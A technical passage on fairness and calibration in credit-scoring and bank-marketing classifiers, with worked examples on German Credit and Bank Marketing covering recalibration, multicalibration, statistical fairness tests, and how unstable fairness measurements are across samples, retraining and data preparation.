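In a small group, much of the apparent prediction error may be chance. Persson and colleagues therefore correct only part of it, and correct less when the estimate is noisier. If predictions for young clients appear 2 points too low, for example, they would add less than 2 points to each. This correction makes the group averages more accurate, but it can also change whom the firm targets and reduce its profit.

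Fairness rules can also move benefits between people who are all badly off. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) studied the assignment of people to programmes and found that equal opportunity required cut-offs, especially those for past earnings, to differ between groups. On average, two clusters of people gained, two lost and one was unaffected. Places mostly moved between people with a weak attachment to the labour market, rather than to them from people with a stronger one.

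Groups that receive offers at the same rate can also benefit at different rates. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) studies decisions in which a planner can recommend something but can't make people take it. Sales calls are like this. If a bank calls 20% of each group, and the calls persuade 5% of the people reached in one group and 15% in the other, then 1% of the first group and 3% of the second open deposits because of the campaign. To equalize these shares, the bank would have to call the first group at three times the rate of the second, which would also mean many more unwanted calls.

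*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging such policies by their consequences instead of requiring equal decisions or error rates. Its example is a programme that gives low-income people rides to court. A bank taking this approach would have to decide how many unwanted calls are acceptable for each useful deposit, and how much it matters who receives them.

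Some of these conflicts may be milder if firms can target well without using demographics. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) used repeated marketing experiments to estimate how responsive customers are. About 80% of the gains they attribute to personalisation came from this underlying responsiveness rather than from observable characteristics. But responsiveness may vary with age, so a bank that used it would still need to compare how often it called each age group.

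## Calibration: whether a score means what it says

A bank that calculates its threshold from profits and losses treats each score as a probability of repayment. If borrowers with a score of 88% don't repay 88% of the time, the threshold no longer separates profitable loans from unprofitable ones. Atif and Giudici point out that lenders also use scores before the final decision, for instance to set prices and choose which applications to review, so an inaccurate score can do harm even when the bank grants the loan.

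A classifier is calibrated if, among people with a score of p, a share p has the positive outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p

Calibration within groups requires scores to match actual repayment rates among young and older borrowers separately. This is slightly stricter than sufficiency, which only requires people with the same score to have the same chance of repayment in every group. If 60% of the people scored at 70% repay in both age groups, that score satisfies sufficiency but isn't calibrated.

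Scores can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group. Suppose a lender gave each of the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit a 70% chance of repaying. Since 700 of them repaid, the scores would be calibrated overall. But only 57.9% of borrowers aged 25 or under repaid, compared with 72.8% of older borrowers, so 70% is too high for the younger group and too low for the older one.

A calibrated score can still be wrong for individual people. If half the people scored at 70% have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 50% chance, the score is calibrated because the average chance is 70%, but it is wrong for everyone in the group.

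### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

The area under the ROC curve measures only how well the scores rank people. Squaring every score turns 90% into 81% and 50% into 25%, but the ranking and the area stay the same. The constant score of 70%, by contrast, is calibrated overall, but its area is 0.5, no better than random, because every borrower gets the same score.

Accuracy can also be perfect when the scores are badly wrong. If a classifier gives a 51% chance of repayment to everyone who will repay and 49% to everyone who won't, it makes no mistakes at a threshold of 50%. But a bank that required an 80% chance of repayment would refuse every applicant.

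### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups people by score range and plots the share in each group who had the positive outcome against the group's average score. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. The made-up classifier below gives its safest borrowers scores that are too high, so its last point would fall below the diagonal.

| Range of scores | People | Average score | Share who repaid | Gap |
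|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 200 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 80–100% | 500 | 90% | 74% | 16 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each range. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 percentage points, usually written as 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. Lower is better. If everyone in a range has that range's average score, this classifier's Brier score is 0.222. Giving everyone a score of 70% would result in 0.210, so the classifier does worse than a constant even though its scores contain some information about who will repay. Replacing its three scores with 60%, 70% and 74% would lower the Brier score to 0.207. That 0.015 improvement is the part due to miscalibration, and the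 rest depends on how well the classifier separates good borrowers from bad ones. A single Brier score therefore can't show whether the problem is poor calibration or poor separation.

ECE also overstates miscalibration in small samples, which is a serious problem for a file the size of German Credit. If ten borrowers each have a true 70% chance of repaying, the share who actually repay will miss 70% by about 11 points on average, purely by chance. ECE counts these misses as errors, and a miss in one score range doesn't cancel a miss in another. A perfectly calibrated classifier that spread its scores evenly over ten ranges would have an ECE of about 0.07 for the 190 young borrowers in German Credit and 0.035 for the 810 older ones. An analyst could easily conclude that the classifier was twice as unreliable for the young, when the only difference was the size of the group.

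The choice of ranges also affects the result. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, use a measure that avoids ranges altogether. It lines people up by score, finds the stretch of the line where the total of the scores and the number of positive outcomes are furthest apart, and divides that difference by the number of people. Dividing again by the typical size of a chance error,

σ = (1/n) × √(sum of S × (1 − S)),

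shows whether the gap could be luck. For a calibrated classifier and a large sample, the result averages about 1.6.

In the example where everyone scores 70%, the scores predict that 133 of the 190 young borrowers will repay, but 110 did. When the stretch is the whole group, the gap is 12.1 points, or 3.6 times σ. For older borrowers, the gap is 2.8 points, or 1.8 times σ, which could easily be chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) extends the method to many groups by reporting the largest of their gap-to-σ ratios.

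### The cutoff in German Credit's cost table

In German Credit's cost table, a bad loan costs 5 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1. By the threshold formula from the first section, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above

5 / (1 + 5) = 83.3%

The chance of default must therefore be below 1/6, or 16.7%. Alice, with her score of 88%, qualifies.

This only works if the scores are calibrated. If applicants with a predicted default risk of 12% default 25% of the time, lending to them costs 1.25 per applicant on average, while refusing them would cost 0.75 per applicant.

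### Correcting for the oversampled bad loans

Because of the oversampled bad loans, scores trained on German Credit overstate the risk for the bank's real customers. The correction uses the odds, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a borrower with attributes x are

odds of default given x = [P(x | default) / P(x | repaid)] × overall odds of default

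If the compilers chose at random within the good loans and within the bad ones, the sampling changed only the last term. The correction replaces the sample's overall odds with the real ones. For a real default rate of 5%, which is an assumption, since nobody has published the true figure,

real odds = sample odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.30 / 0.70) = sample odds × 0.123

A borrower with a predicted default risk of 50% has sample odds of 1, so the real odds are 0.123 and the chance of default is 0.123 / 1.123, or about 11%. That is below the 16.7% cutoff, so the bank would approve the loan instead of refusing it. The bank could make the same decisions by keeping the original scores and raising the cutoff to 62%.

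The decision depends on the assumed default rate. If 10% of the bank's loans actually defaulted, the same borrower's risk would be 21% and the bank should still refuse. The bank should lend to this borrower only if the actual default rate is below about 7.9%. The correction never changes the order of the borrowers, so a paper needs it when comparing acceptance rates or costs, but not when reporting only the area under the ROC curve.

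### Does the cost table already allow for the sampling?

Correcting the scores would be a mistake if whoever set the costs had already adjusted them to the sample. The 1994 release gives the two costs without explaining where they came from. If they mean that a real bad loan costs the bank five times as much as a refused good one, the analyst should correct the scores before applying the 1/6 cutoff. If the 5 was already adjusted for the share of bad loans in the file, the analyst should apply the cutoff to the raw scores, because correcting them too would count the sampling twice. Under this second reading, a real bad loan would cost about 41 times as much as a refused good one if the real default rate were 5%, since the compilers would have picked bad loans at about eight times the rate of good ones.

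One reason to prefer the first reading is that the other implies the bank lost money on lending, assuming the cost of refusing a good borrower is the profit the bank misses. If the costs were already adjusted to fit the sample, the 700 good loans earned 700 units and the 300 bad ones lost 1,500. The bank would have lost more than twice what it earned, whatever its real default rate, because the adjustment cancels out the effect of the sampling. On the first reading, 1,000 real loans with 50 defaults would have earned 950 and lost 250. Still, the ratio may just be a round number someone chose for a benchmark.

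The choice of population can reverse a comparison. On the raw file, refusing everyone costs 700 and accepting everyone costs 1,500. With the same costs but a 5% default rate, refusing 1,000 applicants costs 950 and accepting them costs 250. A paper that ranks classifiers by total cost therefore needs to state which population the ranking applies to.

### Class weights and synthetic rows

Researchers often create the same distortion themselves. Subscribers are so rare in the older version of Bank Marketing that a classifier may predict "no" for nearly everyone at the usual 50% threshold. Researchers often respond with class weighting, which counts each subscriber 7.55 times in training so that both outcomes carry equal weight.

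If the model fits well, the weights multiply the odds by 7.55, and a client with a 4% chance of subscribing gets a score of 24%. The bank would wrongly phone this client in the earlier example, where a €5 call was worth making only above a 5% chance. Dividing the odds by 7.55 corrects the score, but the bank could have avoided the distortion by lowering the threshold instead of using weights.

Synthetic oversampling is harder to undo. The best-known version, SMOTE, takes two subscribers with similar attributes and creates a synthetic client somewhere between them. From subscribers aged 30 and 40, it might create one aged 35. Adding these clients raises the base rate as weighting does, but it also changes which kinds of subscriber are common in the data, so no single factor will restore the odds. The analyst has to recalibrate the scores on real clients and keep synthetic ones out of the test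 data.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration adjusts a finished classifier using people it didn't train on. Platt scaling takes the total z behind each score and fits two numbers, a and b, so that

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

matches the outcomes as closely as possible. If a is below 1, extreme scores move towards the middle. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, Alice's z of 2 becomes 1 and her score falls from 88% to 73%. The number b moves everyone up or down. The oversampling correction is a special case with a = 1 and b = 2.1, which would raise Alice to about 98%. Temperature scaling, a simpler relative, fits only a, so it can't repair a wrong base rate.

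Platt scaling assumes that a smooth curve describes the error. Isotonic regression assumes only that people with higher scores should be at least as likely to repay. Suppose 100 people have each of four scores:

| Original score | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 55 | 75 | 65 | 92 |
| New score | 55% | 70% | 70% | 92% |

Isotonic regression starts with the observed shares and finds where they fall as the score rises. Here they fall from 75% to 65%, so it merges the two groups and gives all 200 people their joint rate of 70%. It repeats this until no share is lower than the one before. The method's greater freedom makes it more likely to fit noise when few people have each score.

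Both methods use only the score. If young borrowers scored at 70% repay 60% of the time and older ones 75% of the time, any single correction will be wrong for at least one group. A bank could fit a separate curve for each group, but then a borrower's age would affect the score directly. If the bank also fitted curves for young women, married tenants and every other combination, it would soon have too little data for each curve.

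### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated on many groups at once, including overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published the original algorithm in 2018.

1. The analyst lists the groups and chooses the largest acceptable error.
2. The algorithm divides the scores into narrow ranges, such as 60–70%.
3. It looks for a group and a range where the average score differs from the observed rate by more than the acceptable error.
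4. It shifts the scores of those people by the difference.
5. It searches again, and stops when it finds no more such errors.

The repetition matters because one correction can cause another error. Suppose 150 borrowers have a score of 70%: 50 young tenants, of whom 25 repaid; 50 young home owners, of whom 35 repaid; and 50 older tenants, of whom 35 repaid. Among the young borrowers, 60 of 100 repaid, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 60%. The only tenants at 60% are now the young ones, half of whom repaid, so it lowers their scores to 50%. That leaves the young home owners at 60%, but 70% of them repaid, so it raises their scores back to 70%. Each group's score now matches its repayment rate.

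To score new applicants, the bank has to save the corrections and apply them in the same order, so *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores them as a list of rules.

In theory the procedure does not reduce accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the corrections only lower the average squared error, though they make the model more complicated. With limited data, however, the algorithm can correct for differences that arose by chance. The number of people needed for a guarantee grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the acceptable error, so halving α multiplies that number by 16. German Credit, with 190 young borrowers spread over all the ranges, is far too small.

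MCGrad, a newer method from Tax and colleagues, tries to avoid some of these problems. It trains a set of small decision trees to correct the classifier's score, using that score as an additional input column. It repeats this with the corrected score until another round no longer helps on held-out data. The analyst names the columns that matter, such as age and sex, and the trees find the groups.

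### When multicalibration helped on banking data

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of these methods. It reports more than 40,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on five tabular datasets, three of them from banking. For Bank Marketing, it defines 15 overlapping groups by age, job, marital status, education and housing loan. The table gives the calibration error in the worst-off group, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over the ranges. The last column shows results for a later family of algorithms that treat the search for errors as a two-player game.

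| Model | No correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Original multi-calibration | Game-based multi-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Neural network | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Logistic regression | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| Support vector machine | 0.106 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
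| Naive Bayes | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The first three models were already well calibrated, and multicalibration improved them little more than isotonic regression did. Naive Bayes treats every column as separate evidence, which makes it overconfident. Multicalibration improved it greatly, but isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement. The support vector machine produced only yes-or-no outputs, which Hansen and colleagues treated as scores of 100% and 0%, so a poor result was to be expected.

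The original algorithm's results are suspicious because they are identical for all six models. Its accuracy was also 87.9% every time, about what a classifier gets by predicting "no" for everyone. Hansen and colleagues let the search reserve all the training data for the correction, in which case every client started with a score of 50%. The winning version therefore probably contained no classifier and learned only the subscription rates of the 15 groups. Such scores are well calibrated within those groups but hardly help a manager decide whom to call. The game-based results for the last three models seem to have the same explanation.

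On the Taiwanese card data, both multicalibration algorithms again produced identical results for every model, with an accuracy of 78.1%. An uncorrected random forest was 82.0% accurate, and its worst-group error was 0.051, almost as low as the original algorithm's 0.049. Measured with ordinary ECE, the same forest's worst-group error was 0.112. One of the 13 groups, married people over 60, has only 225 members, or about 45 in the test data, so chance alone could explain an error of that size.

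Multicalibration did help on 114,185 mortgage applications from Texas. The original algorithm cut the worst-group error of a logistic regression from 0.101 to 0.040, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.087, and accuracy didn't fall. For a random forest, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.048. The outcome in this dataset is the lender's approval, though, not repayment.

Holding back data for the correction can also reduce accuracy. For a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst-group error was lowest with 40% of the training data held back, but accuracy was highest with 10%. The difference in accuracy was about 2 percentage points.

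Hansen and colleagues concluded that models with good overall calibration tend to be multicalibrated already, and that simple methods often fix the rest. Tax and colleagues dispute this. Across 11 datasets, their method, MCGrad, cut the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests at Meta, where most of the team works, MCGrad beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

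The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues searched a far larger set of groups, and six of their datasets are census files with more than 600,000 rows. Files that large make it possible to distinguish even small errors from chance, and they give MCGrad enough data to correct them. MCGrad reduced the error by only 4% on the dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese card holders. It may be useful to a bank with millions of customers, but the public banking datasets provide little evidence of that.

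Simple methods still do well in newer tests. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), Platt scaling cut the overall ECE of a random forest on mortgage data from 0.134 to 0.037 and the worst-group error from 0.198 to 0.113. The multicalibration method in the same comparison reached 0.050 and 0.124.

### Pretrained models for tables

All these experiments started with classifiers trained from scratch on one dataset. Tabular foundation models, by contrast, are neural networks already trained on many tables. A bank would give the model its past cases along with the new applicants, and the model would return scores without further training.

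*TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of these models with five conventional configurations on 160 classification datasets. All 11 ranked ahead of every conventional configuration on accuracy and Brier score, and all but one did so on ECE. The median ECE was 0.018 for TabPFNv3.5, one of the newest models, and 0.029 for carefully tuned XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy, TabPFNv3.5 for Brier score, and Causilo for calibration of the predicted class.

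For a lender, calibration may depend more on the dataset than on the model. TabPFNv3.5's calibration error was above 0.05 on a quarter of the datasets. Calibration was worse on datasets where people with similar attributes often had different outcomes, as borrowers do. Averaging more versions of a model's predictions reliably improved accuracy but didn't reliably improve calibration.

Larger datasets also had lower ECE, though part of this is probably an artefact of sample size. Zhao and colleagues used half of each dataset for testing and sorted the scores into 15 ranges, so a dataset of 1,000 rows would leave about 33 people in each range. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could then have an ECE of roughly 0.05. Their classification results don't break calibration down by age or sex, so a bank would have to test that on its own customers.

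### Calibrated scores, unequal errors

A classifier can be calibrated in every group and still have very different error rates between groups, as the conflict between sufficiency and separation implies. The table shows an invented classifier for German Credit that gives only two scores, 80% and 40%. Both scores are exactly right in both age groups, and the totals match the real numbers of borrowers who repaid. The bank lends to everyone with a score above 60%.

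| | 25 or under | Over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 85 people, 68 repaid | 665 people, 532 repaid |
| Score of 40% | 105 people, 42 repaid | 145 people, 58 repaid |
| True positive rate | 62% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 60% |

The bank refuses 38% of reliable young borrowers but only 10% of reliable older ones. Calibration determines what each score means but not how many people get it, and more than half of the young borrowers have the lower score. Recalibrating would not change this, because the scores are already calibrated. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) therefore treats fair decisions as a separate step, adjusting how the bank acts on the scores after multicalibration has made them reliable.

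Better information about the young would help more directly. Of the 105 young borrowers with a score of 40%, 42 repaid, and a column that identified some of them would let the bank lend to them without taking on more bad loans. Calibration gives the bank no reason to look for such a column. The bank could ignore everything about young applicants except their age and give each of them a score of 57.9%. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the bank would refuse every young applicant, including the 110 who would have repaid.

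## How far a fairness measurement can be trusted

Researchers usually measure a gap between groups on a test set, a part of the data they held back from training. The result can mislead for four reasons. The test set may contain unusual borrowers. Chance also affects training, so repeating the same procedure may produce a model with a different gap. Preparing the data in another reasonable way may change the result. And several models may be equally accurate but treat people differently, in which case the gap depends on which one the researcher picked.

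### Sampling error in German Credit

If an analyst tests a classifier on 300 borrowers chosen at random from German Credit, about 57 of them will be 25 or under, and about 33 of those 57 will have repaid. The true positive rate for young borrowers depends only on those 33 people, so changing the classifier's decision about one of them moves the rate by about 3 percentage points.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true gap in 95% of random samples. For a gap in true positive rates, the range extends on either side of the measured gap by roughly

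margin = 1.96 × √(t₁(1 − t₁)/n₁ + t₂(1 − t₂)/n₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the two true positive rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who repaid. If the classifier accepts 80% of reliable borrowers in both age groups, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/33 + 0.16/177), or about 15 points. The false positive rate is even less certain because fewer people defaulted.

| Measure (assumed rate in both groups) | People 25 or under | People over 25 | Margin either way |
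|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (70%) | 57 | 243 | 13 points |
| True positive rate (80%) | 33 | 177 | 15 points |
| False positive rate (40%) | 24 | 66 | 23 points |

If the classifier accepted 25 of the 33 reliable young borrowers and 150 of the 177 reliable older ones, the gap in acceptance rates would be 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 25. The classifier might be refusing reliable young borrowers far more often than reliable older ones, or it might slightly favour the young borrowers.

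A larger test set narrows the margin slowly, because halving it takes four times as many people. Testing all 1,000 borrowers in turn, as in the tenfold procedure from the first section, would still leave a margin of about 8 points. With the same mix of borrowers, a margin of 5 points would require about 2,650 people, and a margin of 1 point about 66,000.

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) show in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* that small samples can give badly wrong estimates of fairness. They repeatedly drew 50, 100 or 200 people from the test sets of four real datasets and compared the gap between groups in each sample with the gap in the full test set. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign, making the disadvantaged group look favoured. They also simulated two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up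 a fifth of the population, and a fifth of each group had the positive outcome. Measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point took at least 96,000 people with known outcomes.

They also describe a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible true positive rate as equally likely and then updates on the counts. In the example, 25 acceptances and 8 refusals among reliable young borrowers give a Beta(26, 9) distribution, where each number is one more than the count. The older borrowers' counts give Beta(151, 28). The analyst draws a random rate from each distribution thousands of times, each time subtracting the younger borrowers' rate from the older borrowers'. The middle 95% of the differences runs from about −4 to 26 points, and the older borrowers' rate is higher in about nine in ten draws. An analyst could report the probability that older borrowers have the higher rate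 instead of just calling the gap "not significant".

Ji and colleagues narrow the interval further by using people whose outcomes are unknown. Their method uses the known outcomes to recalibrate the scores in each group, then treats the recalibrated scores as outcome probabilities for everyone else. This works if the people with known outcomes are a random sample. In lending, outcomes are known only for applicants the bank accepted, so selective labels could bias the result.

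Another solution is to put more members of the small group in the test set. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that representation matters at least as much in testing as in training. But German Credit has only 190 young borrowers. A test set with 100 of them and 200 older borrowers would reduce the margin for true positive rates only from 15 points to 12, and would leave 90 young borrowers for training.

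### Statistical tests of fairness

Hurlin and colleagues turn each definition of fairness into a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that the model is fair, for example that acceptance doesn't depend on group membership. The analyst counts the accepted and refused people in each group, works out how many there would be if both groups had the same acceptance rate, and adds up

(observed − expected)² / expected

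over the four counts. If the model were fair, the total would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a higher total leads the analyst to reject fairness.

The classifier with equal predictive values from the section on definitions accepted 110 of 190 young borrowers and 590 of 810 older ones. Equal acceptance rates would have meant 133 and 567. The chi-square statistic for this difference is 16.4. A fair model would produce a value at least that large by chance about once in 20,000 tests, and this probability is the p-value. With the same acceptance rates, the p-value would be 0.03 in a sample of 300 and 0.20 in a sample of 100. The gap is 15 points in all three cases, but the classifier would pass the test at the usual 0.05 threshold only in the smallest sample.

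To test separation, the analyst calculates one total for people who repaid and another for people who did not, then compares their sum with 5.99. To test sufficiency, the analyst checks whether repayment depends on group membership among people with similar scores.

Hurlin and colleagues applied six such tests to six types of model trained on German Credit, comparing men and women. Of the 36 tests, 18 rejected fairness when the models could use the sex column, but only 2 did when they couldn't, both for a neural network. If all the models were fair, chance alone would produce about two rejections, although the tests overlap, so the comparison is rough.

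A model can pass a fairness test without being fair. Five of the six models without the sex column passed every test, including those for equal acceptance rates and equal error rates. In the data, the two groups' repayment rates differ by more than 7 percentage points. If that difference is real, a useful model can't have both equal acceptance rates and equal error rates, so each of the five must have passed at least one test it should have failed. Hurlin and colleagues point out that this conflict concerns the true rates, while a test allows for uncertainty about them. This is how a model can pass both tests, but it may pass only because the sample is too small to reveal a difference.

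Small samples also exaggerate the gaps they detect. If a classifier's true positive rates were really 75% for young borrowers and 85% for older ones, a test on 300 people would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. To be statistically significant, the measured gap would have to be at least about 15 points, which is 1.5 times the real gap.

The German Credit results have two other problems. The dataset doesn't identify which borrowers were women, so the study compared borrowers who had one code for sex and marital status with everyone else. Hurlin and colleagues also evaluated the models on the data they had trained them on, which makes models look more accurate than they are and can change the measured gaps between groups. The fairness tests are still valid for any two correctly identified groups, but the results don't support the findings about women.

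Their second example avoids both problems. They trained models on 17,408 Taiwanese card holders and tested them on another 8,575, using a genuine sex column. Most models passed, but XGBoost failed on acceptance rates and true positive rates, and a neural network failed on acceptance rates. They suggest that the other models passed because sex has no significant correlation with default. In the full dataset, however, men's default rate was more than 3 percentage points higher than women's, a difference far too large to be chance among 30,000 people. A more likely explanation is that the difference is too small to have much effect on most models' decisions.

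### Finding the columns behind a gap

When a model fails a fairness test, Hurlin and colleagues look for the columns responsible. They give everyone the same value in one column, rerun the model without retraining it, and repeat the test. If the model passes with at least one value, they call that column a "candidate variable". The idea is that several columns together may reveal a person's group, and holding one constant can break the link.

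When applied to a decision tree that had failed the test for equal acceptance rates on German Credit, the method identified six columns: loan duration, credit history, purpose, savings, checking account and telephone. The telephone column is the most interesting because it had only a weak connection with either repayment or the borrower's supposed sex. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the test's p-value from 0.02 to 0.52, while the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

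Retraining the tree without a candidate column was less reliable. When credit history, purpose or savings was left out, the new tree still failed the test, probably because it could combine other columns to replace the missing one.

The method can point to columns worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that they caused the gap. Setting a column to one value for everyone can also help a model pass the test by making the model less informative. For example, setting every loan's duration to eight months made the tree pass, but the area under the curve dropped to 0.720. In the extreme case, a model that gave everyone the same score would pass. Trying many columns and values until one passes also makes the final p-value look better than it should, so an analyst should check the chosen column and value on people whose data weren't used in the search.

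### Training the same model again

Two runs of the same training procedure can produce different models because they use different rows or, as in neural networks, start from different random numbers. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained a standard classifier ten times on each of several datasets, changing the test set and the random starting point each time. The table gives the average result and the standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differed. The last column shows a task with 195,665 people from American census surveys.

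| | German Credit, by age | Bank Marketing, by age | Census income, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 82.4% ± 0.1 |
| Gap in acceptance rates | 12.2 ± 6.0 points | 10.9 ± 4.3 points | 9.8 ± 0.4 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 8.3 ± 6.1 points | 6.2 ± 4.9 points | 6.2 ± 0.5 points |

Han and colleagues found the same average gap in true positive rates on Bank Marketing and the census data, but the gap varied ten times as much on Bank Marketing. Only about 1,070 of the 41,188 clients in their version of Bank Marketing belong to the smaller age group, and only the subscribers among them count towards that group's true positive rate. Han and colleagues recommend against using either banking dataset to evaluate fairness methods.

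The average gap in German Credit is also weaker evidence than it seems. Han and colleagues appear to have averaged the gaps without regard to direction, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% in both age groups, tested repeatedly on 300 borrowers, would still have an average gap of about 6 points, with a standard deviation of nearly 5.

These runs changed both the training and the test set, so they can't show how much each contributed. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, separate the two by keeping the test set fixed. They create 101 versions of the training data by drawing rows at random with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They train one model on each version and compare the models' decisions about the same people. They repeat this on ten different test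 sets.

Individual models had very different error rates for the same group. Cooper and colleagues combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction for people whose predictions differed too much between models. Most gaps between groups became small or disappeared, including those in German Credit, even though they used no method designed to improve fairness. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these datasets comes from researchers testing only a few models.

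That conclusion is convincing as a criticism of studies that test a single model, but it doesn't prove that the datasets are fair. Leaving out the most contested people changes who is being compared, and a fairly large gap can go undetected in a dataset of 1,000 loans. One larger gap also persisted in the Adult income data, where random forests missed high earners more often among men than among women, by 6.3 percentage points on average. Combining the models reduced this gap to between 4.1 and 5.8 points, depending on the method.

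### Seven ways of preparing Bank Marketing

Simson and colleagues examined nine Bank Marketing papers, which between them used seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and age split. To measure how much these choices matter, they prepared the data in all seven ways and trained the same 13 models on each. Twelve were standard configurations from AutoGluon, a program that automates model training, and the other was a logistic regression. They averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test data.

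They then ranked the models on performance and on fairness. The performance measure was the F1 score, which combines the positive predictive value (PPV) and the true positive rate (TPR):

F1 = 2 / (1/PPV + 1/TPR)

The F1 score is high only when the true positive rate and the positive predictive value are both high. In the first section's Bank Marketing example, a true positive rate of 90% and a positive predictive value of 23% would give an F1 score of only 0.37. Simson and colleagues call their fairness measure the equalized odds difference, but their formula compares only true positive rates, while separation also requires equal false positive rates.

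A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between preparations was 0.75 for rankings by F1 score but 0.04 for rankings by fairness, and some pairs of fairness rankings had a negative correlation. One model was the second fairest under one preparation and the second least fair under another. A bank that chose the fairest model under one preparation would therefore do little better under another than by choosing at random.

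Among models trained on data prepared the same way, the gap between groups in true positive rates was about 10 percentage points larger for the least fair model than for the fairest. Fairness rankings based on acceptance rates were more stable than those based on true positive rates. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, since acceptance rates use everyone in the test set while true positive rates use only subscribers. When they repeated the study with algorithms designed to improve fairness, the rankings were again unstable.

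Part of the instability is reasonable because the rankings are based on different attributes, and a model that treats age groups equally may not treat married and unmarried clients equally. The rest may come from sampling error. Comparing rankings from different splits of identically prepared data would help separate the two causes. If those rankings also disagreed, chance would be the main problem, and standardizing the data preparation wouldn't solve it.

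The study probably understates the effect of data preparation because it didn't vary the unprotected columns. Every model could use all of them, including the length of the call, and researchers who removed that column might get different rankings.

Data preparation also affects results on German Credit. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares borrowers between 25 and 60 with everyone else, while most papers divide them at 25. In the earlier table of age bands, adding the 51 borrowers aged 60 or over to the young group reduces the gap in default rates from 15 percentage points to about 11. Han and colleagues also found that two papers reported an accuracy of about 69% on German Credit, below the 70% a program would get by accepting everyone, while another reported 78%.

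### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar accuracy make different decisions about the same people. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 75 of the 300 borrowers in a test set, so both are 75% accurate. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 75 borrowers, but they disagree about 150, half of the test set, if none of their mistakes overlap.

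Hurlin and colleagues trained decision trees on German Credit with different settings, such as how many times a tree could split the borrowers into smaller groups. Two of the trees were almost equally accurate, but only one passed the fairness test for equal acceptance rates.

| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| Correct decisions | 81.5% | 82.1% |
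| Cost of mistakes | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| p-value for equal acceptance rates | 0.53 | 0.004 |

The cost is the share of reliable borrowers the tree refused plus twice the share of unreliable borrowers it accepted. The second tree's cost was 17% higher, so two models can be equal on one performance measure and clearly different on another.

These results don't show that changing the settings often makes a model unfair. Hurlin and colleagues tried 891 combinations of settings and kept only trees that failed the test and had an area under the curve between 0.83 and 0.92. Just 33, or 3.7%, qualified. If all 891 trees were fair and the tests were independent, about 45 would fail by chance. The tests all used the same borrowers, so they were not independent, but many of the failures could still be due to chance.

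Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement for each person separately. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two randomly chosen models from the same training procedure make the same decision about that person. If B models include B₁ that accept the person and B₀ that refuse, it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

An applicant whom all 101 models accept has a self-consistency of 1. If 81 accept and 20 refuse, it is 0.68. If they split 51 to 50, it is just under 0.5, and choosing one of the models is like tossing a coin. Self-consistency captures the same problem for the applicant as multiplicity does, but it isn't strictly a measure of multiplicity because the models don't all have to be equally accurate.

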